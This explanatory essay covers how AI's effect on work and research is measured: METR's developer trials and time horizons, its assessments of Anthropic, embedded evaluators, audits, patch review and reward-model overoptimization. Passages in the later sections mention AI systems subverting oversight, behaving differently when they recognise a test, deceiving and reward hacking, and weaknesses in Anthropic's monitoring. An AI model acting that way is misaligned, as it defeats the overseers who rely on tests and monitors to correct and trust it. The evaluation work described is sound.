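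METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks about equally hard on average, so a difference in completion times should be due to AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

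Those tools are long out of date. The result is now useful mainly as evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down, although Kwa attributes some of the error to inexperience with AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because the trial had lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

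Anyone who submitted a task risked having to do it without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Other people wouldn't join the study, and METR had made that more likely by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 10 hours each by hand and 9.5 hours with AI, and the other two each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 80, a third less. If the developer submits only the first eight, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that enter the trial, but it can't correct for how the developer chose them.

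Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest to do by hand, the finished ones make work without AI look faster than it was. Time had become hard to record, too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that its central estimate was probably "a bad proxy for the real productivity impact".

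The bias gets worse as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, which would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks. But even more of the keenest users might stay away, and the estimate would be less precise. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent developers from choosing, but the researchers would then decide which work counts.

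### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's best-known measure avoids the problem of withheld tasks by testing models on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has a given chance of success. METR usually gets the human times by paying skilled people to do the tasks. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

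P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b is how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because a task with t = h has a success rate of 50%. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours has an 80% horizon of only five hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, using a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because it couldn't get reliable figures above 16 hours from its previous set. The best models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the latest estimate is that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

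A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people who are new to the project. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so the figure doesn't mean that a model works unattended for 27 hours. It also doesn't mean that a model could replace 27 hours of an experienced employee's work, because someone who already knows the code would usually be quicker than the people who were timed.

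Most tasks in the measure are easy to check, for practical reasons. Evaluating a model on METR's earlier set took about 1,000 runs, and scoring that many is far cheaper with a program than with experts. Models are also likely to be unusually good at such tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so developers can train models most easily on problems whose answers a program can check, and these are among the tasks on which models improve fastest.

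METR's other results support the same conclusion. Its agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automated scoring, much as maintainers rejected patches that had passed every test. Newsroom America reports that in one of the judgement tasks from November, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon also leaves out the time people spend checking a model's work. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an engineer eight hours, and the engineer does the task by hand if the model fails. If a program can check the answer without taking any of the engineer's time, the engineer spends four hours on average and works twice as fast. If the engineer needs an hour to check it, the average is five hours. If checking takes four hours, the average is eight and the model saves no time. A model can therefore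 save a lot of time on work that a program can check and none on work that a person has to review carefully, even if its time horizon is the same for both.

Multiplying the length of a task by a given factor doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons can therefore double at a steady rate even when models' underlying ability improves faster in some periods than in others.

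Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam converted scores on a different index into METR's units, and the companies may define success differently. Still, one would expect the benchmark-based horizons to be longer, because real research tasks are messier than METR's.

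### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company could judge whether AI is speeding up AI research by looking at the results of that research instead of its inputs. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

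The public evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

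This measure is closer to the goal than lines of code, because unneeded code won't raise a model's scores. But it still depends on benchmarks, which Anthropic's models increasingly saturate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it's unclear how far the finding extends to more complex work.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

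Anthropic had collected this redacted evidence and METR had read it, so it wasn't hard to measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, and they can't tell whether the missing evidence would make them more or less convinced.

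An earlier disclosure shows that reporting only that a measurement is below a threshold can hide how close it is. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

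In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

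### Proposals for more indicators

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that no single number can track the automation of AI research. They propose a set of metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers. Some of these metrics would show how far automation has gone. These include how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it allocates its computing power, and how much of its research spending goes to capital instead of labour.

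Other proposed metrics track consequences that measures of speed don't cover. A company could record how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, review past work to see whether human oversight was effective, and log incidents in which AI systems subverted that oversight. It could also measure whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

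Chan and colleagues accept that companies won't publish everything, and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only totals for the whole industry. That would protect commercial secrets, but readers couldn't tell from an industry total which company was moving fastest.

They expect the metrics to compensate for each other's weaknesses, which works only where the weaknesses differ. Lines of code and estimates of speed both rise when people take on quick tasks of little value, so agreement between them is weak evidence that research has accelerated. A record of researchers' time is more independent and would help most in interpreting Anthropic's 45-fold figure. Headcount and spending are easy to track but ambiguous, since a company might employ fewer researchers because AI has taken over their work or because money is short.

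## Adding the evidence a metric leaves out

Talking to a company's managers may reveal why its headcount fell, which the figure alone can't show. Rachel Thomas, who wrote *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, and the mathematician David Uminsky propose four ways to recover such evidence: using several metrics, having outsiders audit the system, combining the numbers with qualitative accounts, and involving the people the system affects.

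### Several metrics, and pairs that expose gaming

To use several metrics, a company lists the qualities it cares about, finds at least a rough measure of each, and reports the results side by side. This adds qualities that the company could have measured before but didn't. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's rating, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Even a crude measure of art teaching, such as hours of lessons, removes some of the pressure to cut it. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is good evidence that a second measure can reveal a failure. Its scores looked fair when compared with patients' costs but unfair when compared with their illnesses.

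Extra metrics add little if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to prevent cheating, as Manheim notes, and it takes more time away from lessons.

It's often more useful to add a paired metric, one that should get worse if people game the first. Pushy salespeople can raise this month's sales, but fewer of their customers will come back, so a manager can watch repeat sales too. For AI coding, *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) recommends pairing measures of software delivery with the cost of each accepted change and how often engineers have to rework code. The article comes from DORA, a Google research programme on how software teams perform.

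Suppose an engineer uses 40 million tokens a month, at $5 per million, to produce 20 accepted changes. Each change costs $10 in tokens. If the engineer runs pointless agents until monthly use reaches 400 million tokens, the cost per change rises to $100, which a manager should notice. But if the engineer also splits every change into ten small ones, the cost per change falls back to $10. The cost can also rise for good reasons, such as harder bugs, so a manager should look at the work before accusing anyone of gaming the metric.

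Conaway gives examples of companies that watch outcomes instead of tokens, but doesn't test whether paired metrics catch gaming. MedTech Corp.'s records are better evidence, because counting repeated queries revealed gaming that wasn't visible in the total. But the researchers counted these queries afterwards. If employees had expected the count, they might have found ways around it.

### Outside audits

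In an outside audit, people who don't depend on the developer choose the tests, run them and publish the results. This can uncover evidence that the developer didn't think to collect or would prefer not to find.

Face analysis provides some of the best evidence that audits work. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' systems for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. The contrast suggests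 that the audit made a difference, although the companies also differed in other ways.

An auditor without inside access can still learn a lot from a system's outputs. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* examined Crystal and Humantic AI, two tools that claim to infer job applicants' personalities. Crystal often scored the same CV differently as a PDF than as plain text, which is a strong reason to doubt that the scores measure personality. But outsiders can't examine design decisions or interview the people involved without the company's help. This audit also covered only the numerical scores, although the tools' written profiles probably influence employers too.

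Audits usually come late, and *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps* observes that they often find problems caused by choices developers made at the start. Auditors also use metrics, and *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* warns that Goodhart's law applies to these too. A developer that knows which tests an auditor will run can prepare for them, as a vendor could tune its assistant to the software company's 400 bugs.

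### Accounts from users and other people affected

Qualitative accounts include interviews, written comments and close readings of individual cases. They can reveal things nobody thought to measure, because a person can raise a subject that a form has no box for. OpenAI's testers did this when they said the sycophantic version of GPT-4o felt slightly off.

Most of the evidence for such accounts is similar stories, which people remember because the warning turned out to be right. Testers must also sometimes feel uneasy about models that turn out fine. A company could measure how reliable its testers' hunches are by recording them before each launch and checking them a few months later.

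Involving affected people means asking them what would count as success or harm before choosing a metric, and giving them some power to change it. This helps when the designers have defined the goal badly, a mistake that more careful measurement won't correct. For the coding assistant, the company might ask the engineers who get called when code fails at night.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried a thorough version of this in *WeBuildAI*. A charity that passes on donated food needed an algorithm to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they thought the choice should be made, and the algorithm combined the models' votes. The researchers found that this made the procedure fairer and improved the distribution of food. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single charity, and people who have time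 to take part may want different things from those who don't.

Listening to complaints is cheaper, and complaints were enough to make MedTech halve its quota before anyone had studied the queries.

### Results for groups and individual cases

Reporting results by subgroup shows differences that an average hides, as with the two hospital models that both scored 90%. An average can even reverse a comparison. If two teams at the software company use different assistants and one team has more of the difficult bugs, that team's assistant can have a lower overall success rate even if it does better on both easy and difficult bugs.

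| | Simple bugs fixed | Difficult bugs fixed | All bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) |
| Assistant B | 255 of 300 (85%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 285 of 400 (71.3%) |

Assistant A does better on both kinds of bug but looks much worse overall because it had more of the difficult ones to fix. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Manheim cites the same effect in rankings of educational results, where some diverse areas rank lower overall although they serve every group of pupils better.

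Results for a subgroup are reliable only if it includes enough cases. If an assistant fixes five out of ten bugs of one kind, its true success rate on that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. A company that checks 20 kinds of bug will also probably find at least one that looks unusual by chance.

When evaluators publish the result for each test case, readers can group the cases themselves. Burnell et al. (2023) argue that aggregate metrics make it hard to understand where AI systems fail, and recommend that researchers publish results for each case. Fithian, for example, needed each model's results on each task to reanalyze time horizons, and couldn't have gotten them from a table of final horizons. Evaluators who want to keep their questions private can still publish the type of each case and whether the model got it right.

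### Reviewing a sample of patches

None of these breakdowns will show whether code is readable if nobody has read it. Suppose a new version of the coding assistant passes the tests on 280 of the company's 400 bugs, or 70%. At half an hour per patch, reading all 280 would take 140 hours. The company could review a sample instead:

1. Write down what makes a patch acceptable, for example that an engineer would merge it without changes.
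2. Use a random-number generator to choose 100 of the 280 passing patches. If someone picks the interesting ones, the results won't represent the rest.
3. Hide which assistant wrote the patches, mix in some human ones and divide them at random among several engineers.
4. Ask each engineer to accept or reject every patch and write a sentence or two explaining why, without consulting the others.
5. Give 20 of the patches to a second engineer as well, to find out how often reviewers disagree.

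If the engineers accept 50 of the 100 patches, the assistant writes an acceptable patch for an estimated 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%, of all bugs. The standard error of the acceptance rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so the rate's 95% interval is about 40% to 60%. Multiplying by 0.70 gives an interval of about 28% to 42% for the final estimate.

That interval covers only the uncertainty from the review sample. The 400 bugs are themselves a sample of those the company will encounter, but allowing for this widens the margin only from 6.9 points to 7.2. The number of reviews affects the margin much more. The results below assume that the engineers accept half the patches each time.

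| Passing patches reviewed | Hours | 95% interval for acceptable patches |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 21% to 49% |
| 100 | 50 | 28% to 42% |
| 280 | 140 | 31% to 39% |

Even 25 reviews would show that far fewer than 70% of the patches are acceptable. But 100 reviews per assistant wouldn't reliably tell apart two assistants with estimates of 35% and 40%, because the interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 15 points.

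The 35% estimate also depends on every patch that failed the tests being bad, but OpenAI's audits found many tests that reject good work. The company could check by having engineers review 30 of the 120 failures. If they accept three, about a tenth of all the failures are probably acceptable, which would raise the estimate by three points to 38%.

### What reviewers' reasons add

The acceptance rate would be 50% whether the rejected patches all had clumsy variable names or all had security holes. The written reasons distinguish these cases. Suppose the 50 rejections fall into the following groups.

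| Main reason for rejection | Patches | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to follow or ignores the project's conventions | 19 | Give the assistant better instructions |
| Fails in a situation the tests don't cover | 14 | Add that situation to the tests |
| Repeats code the project already has | 9 | Tell the assistant to search for existing code first |
| Opens a security hole | 4 | Have a specialist check every patch that handles passwords or payments |
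| Uses an outside library whose licence forbids it | 4 | Give the assistant a list of permitted libraries |

Nobody had thought about licences when planning the review. On a form with fixed categories, those four patches would have ended up under "other", like the falls from haystacks in the mortality statistics. Once the company knows about the problem, it can write a program that checks licences, so a free-text comment can lead to a better metric.

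The reasons also help with decisions that depend on time. If an engineer can fix each of the 19 untidy patches in five minutes, the assistant may be well worth buying despite its low acceptance rate.

A sample is less reliable for finding rare but serious faults. Four security holes in 100 patches suggest about 11 among the 280, but the true number could plausibly be from 3 to 28. If the engineers had found none, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, or eight patches. If a single hole could be disastrous, the company needs a targeted search as well as a random sample.

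### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The software company can review its own patches at any time, but outsiders judging an AI developer usually have only the finished model and whatever the developer publishes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what this evidence leaves out. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, before release. Others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. These omissions are real, although Apollo Research has an interest in the argument because it does this kind of assessment.

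In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore lets evaluators examine the evidence and publish their reasoning. Anthropic can require some redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that the company can't veto METR's conclusions.

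METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

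Jurkovic and colleagues made this finding without working inside Anthropic. Their review was fairly light, used only the company's internal version of the report, and took place before the new arrangement applied. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about overall risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

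OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Transluce's task is to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests, which are themselves proxies, capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. For six weeks from early December, its staff can read selected tests, records of earlier runs and some models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more, and will report what OpenAI refused. OpenAI doesn't pay them, but it approves which staff take part and can request redactions. An OpenAI board committee will receive the full findings, but the public report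 must leave out results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Conversations with employees are also restricted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticized the arrangements in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees matter because "They tell you what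 you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Even with full access, assessors would have to turn private evidence into a judgement that the public can't check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Assessors can partly address the problem by listing what they couldn't see or publish. METR included such a list in its assessment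 of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so readers at least know which kinds of evidence are missing.

### Disagreement, cost and discretion

Reviewers disagree, and METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. In the review of 100 patches, a strict engineer might accept 40 and a lenient one 60, which would give final estimates of 28% and 42%. The choice of engineer could therefore change the estimate by as much as the full width of the 95% interval. Dividing the patches among several engineers reduces the effect of any one person's standards, and the 20 patches with two reviewers show how often reviewers disagree. Some disagreements may also reveal that the company hasn't decided what it wants.

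Someone still has to weigh several metrics against each other, as Artificial Analysis does in its index. The software company can avoid this when one assistant is better on every metric, and can make it easier by ruling out any assistant that falls below a minimum standard for security. Manheim warns that complicated combinations of metrics can make it harder for designers to foresee how people might game them.

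Expert time is expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, which is roughly 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. A language model could review work at far lower cost, but might approve a polished account of a failed task. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model as a judge of simulated customer-service work, using a database to determine whether each attempt had succeeded. With general instructions, the judge had a false-pass rate of 17.3%. Instructions developed from attempts with known outcomes lowered this to 11.5%, though the difference came from only three cases. A company that uses such a judge should still have engineers check a random sample of its verdicts.

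Discretion can also hide bias. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers about 5,000 invented CVs. Those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. No single rejection could have shown this, because the employer might have had a good reason for it. Evaluators who add qualitative judgement to a metric therefore still need numbers to check that judgement. The software company should compare how often each engineer accepts patches from each source, and hide the source from engineers where it can.

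### Formulas against expert judgement

Another objection is that experts often predict less accurately than simple formulas. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

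The formulas don't need carefully chosen weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, discusses a case in which people predicted graduate students' grades from ten facts about each student. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Putting the ten facts on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60.

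Later reviews support the general finding but show that the advantage varies. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts did clearly better in 6–16%. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covered hiring and university admissions. For job performance, predictions correlated 0.44 with the outcome when a formula combined the information and 0.28 when experts combined it in their heads. One reason for the gap is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same case, while a person's answer can depend on mood or on the previous applicant.

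These studies cover repeated predictions in which every case comes with similar information and a later outcome shows who was right. Choosing among hundreds of job applicants fits this description well, but reviewing a patch doesn't, because nobody has a list of the patch's qualities until an engineer has read it, and companies rarely record how each patch turned out. The research therefore doesn't show that the company should trust its 70% pass rate over its engineers. It is better evidence against letting a manager look at ten scores for each assistant and choose by overall impression.

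It also leaves an important role for experts. Dawes argued that people are good at deciding what to look for and at recording it, but much worse at combining what they find. In Hillel Einhorn's *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972), for example, pathologists examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated specific features and then judged the overall severity. Their overall judgements were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their feature ratings predicted survival.

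The software company could divide the work in the same way. Engineers would rate each patch from 0 to 2 on correctness, readability, security and fit with the existing code. The company might accept any patch that scores at least 6 out of 8 and has no zeros. After a year, it could check which accepted patches engineers had to rewrite, and adjust the rule accordingly. The rule would combine the ratings consistently, but it wouldn't correct for an engineer who rated one assistant's patches unfairly.

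Rules also miss rare facts that ought to settle a case. In Meehl's example, a formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. A forbidden licence is another such fact. However, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct. The company could let engineers override its rule if they give a written reason, and count how often they are right.

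## Reducing the pressure on a metric

Better evidence costs money, so a company may have to keep using a metric it knows is incomplete. It can still give people and models less reason to raise the number. The metric then leaves out the same qualities as before, but fewer people sacrifice them for a higher score.

### Measuring without rewarding

The simplest way to reduce the pressure on a metric is to collect it without attaching a reward to it. Manheim suggests that a company could stop using performance figures to award bonuses and instead use them to find employees who are excelling and can mentor those who are falling behind. Such figures can show where to investigate even when they don't explain the cause.

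The company loses whatever motivation the reward provided, which is a serious loss if people do little without a bonus, unlike the builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.

It is also hard to keep a measure free of consequences. Manheim describes a British phonics check for six-year-olds that researchers had validated for finding children at risk of reading difficulties. Officials soon used it to grade teachers and schools.

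People may protect their figures even before money depends on them. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes performance measures in American job-training programmes for disadvantaged people. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Department of Labor began counting how many trainees had jobs when a training centre closed their cases, with no money at stake. The department found that some cases stayed open for two or three years after the trainee's last contact with a centre, apparently because closing them would have recorded a failure. The centres may have expected financial rewards to follow, since the department introduced the measures to prepare for them.

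### Minimum standards

A company can also set a fixed target for a metric instead of rewarding every increase. Suppose the engineer with ten hours a week has to reach 2.24 on the bug metric, which takes five hours. Further bug fixes earn nothing, so the engineer can spend the other five hours on documentation, which brings the week's value to its maximum of 4.47. Manheim expects salespeople with a fixed quota to be less likely to steal credit or alienate customers than those who earn more for every sale.

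The company has to know where to set the minimum. If it asks for 2.83, the engineer needs eight hours and the value falls to 4.24. If the minimum is too low, people may stop once they reach it. Manheim cites climate agreements under which countries that beat their emissions goals could transfer credits to countries that missed theirs. The goals were so easy that there were far too many credits, and nobody had a reason to attempt more ambitious projects.

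A limit can also become a target. After regulators capped airline crews' duty hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could, and some crews may now work longer than before.

A minimum also puts the most pressure on those close to it. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, training centres received extra money if the share of their closed cases that ended in a job exceeded that year's standard. Each year's count started from zero. Suppose the standard is 64%, and a centre has closed 100 cases and has ten open cases of people who have finished training but have no job.

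| Closed cases with jobs (of 100) | Rate if the centre waits | Rate if it closes the ten cases now | Better choice for the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 73% | Close them, since the award is safe |
| 66 | 66% | 60% | Wait until next year |
| 40 | 40% | 36% | Close them, since the award is lost anyway |

Courty and Marschke found in the records that centres far above or far below their standard closed such cases sooner at the end of the year than centres near it. This timing is hard to explain as a way of helping trainees.

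If a minimum proves too high, the company can lower it, as MedTech did when it cut its quota from 200 queries to 100. Gong and colleagues point out that lowering a target also shows which activity depended on the extra pressure, because that activity stops. The company risks losing some useful activity this way.

### Limits on how far training moves a model

Chatbot developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They use this model to score the chatbot's answers and train the chatbot to get higher scores. The scores are most reliable for answers like the ones people compared, so developers often limit how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point.

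The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the trained model gives, developers divide the answer's current probability by its probability before training and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. If nothing has changed, it is zero. If the model now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in 100, it is ln 100, or about 4.6. Developers can stop training at a chosen divergence, or subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the divergence.

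Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation moves a model further from its starting point. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the results. They could then optimise against a smaller model, the proxy, and score each answer with the gold model.

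In one method, called best-of-n, a chatbot writes n answers and a program picks the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here α is the gain from each unit of movement at the start, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks with further movement. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, so the optimisation has produced no net gain. The table compares this proxy with a worse one that has the same α but a β of 0.25.

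| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 | 0.66 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 2.50 | −1.25 |

One thousand answers are too few to choose from with the first proxy and too many with the second. The researchers devised the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted results up to n = 60,000. The last row is far beyond anything they tested.

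Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy scoring answers unlike those it learned from, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It kept the model closer to its starting point but didn't improve the true reward at a given distance. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

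### Later work on the curve

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons of answers. Using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model, they found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

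Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a much larger gold model. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. A developer therefore gains little from moving the model further with few comparisons, or from collecting more comparisons under a tight KL limit.

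More data brings small returns. If the number of comparisons is the bottleneck, having 500 times as many raises the gain by about 40%, and having ten times as many justifies about 2.3 more units of divergence. The experimental results closely matched the predicted dependence on M, although for the smallest reward models log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the law with human preferences or full training runs.

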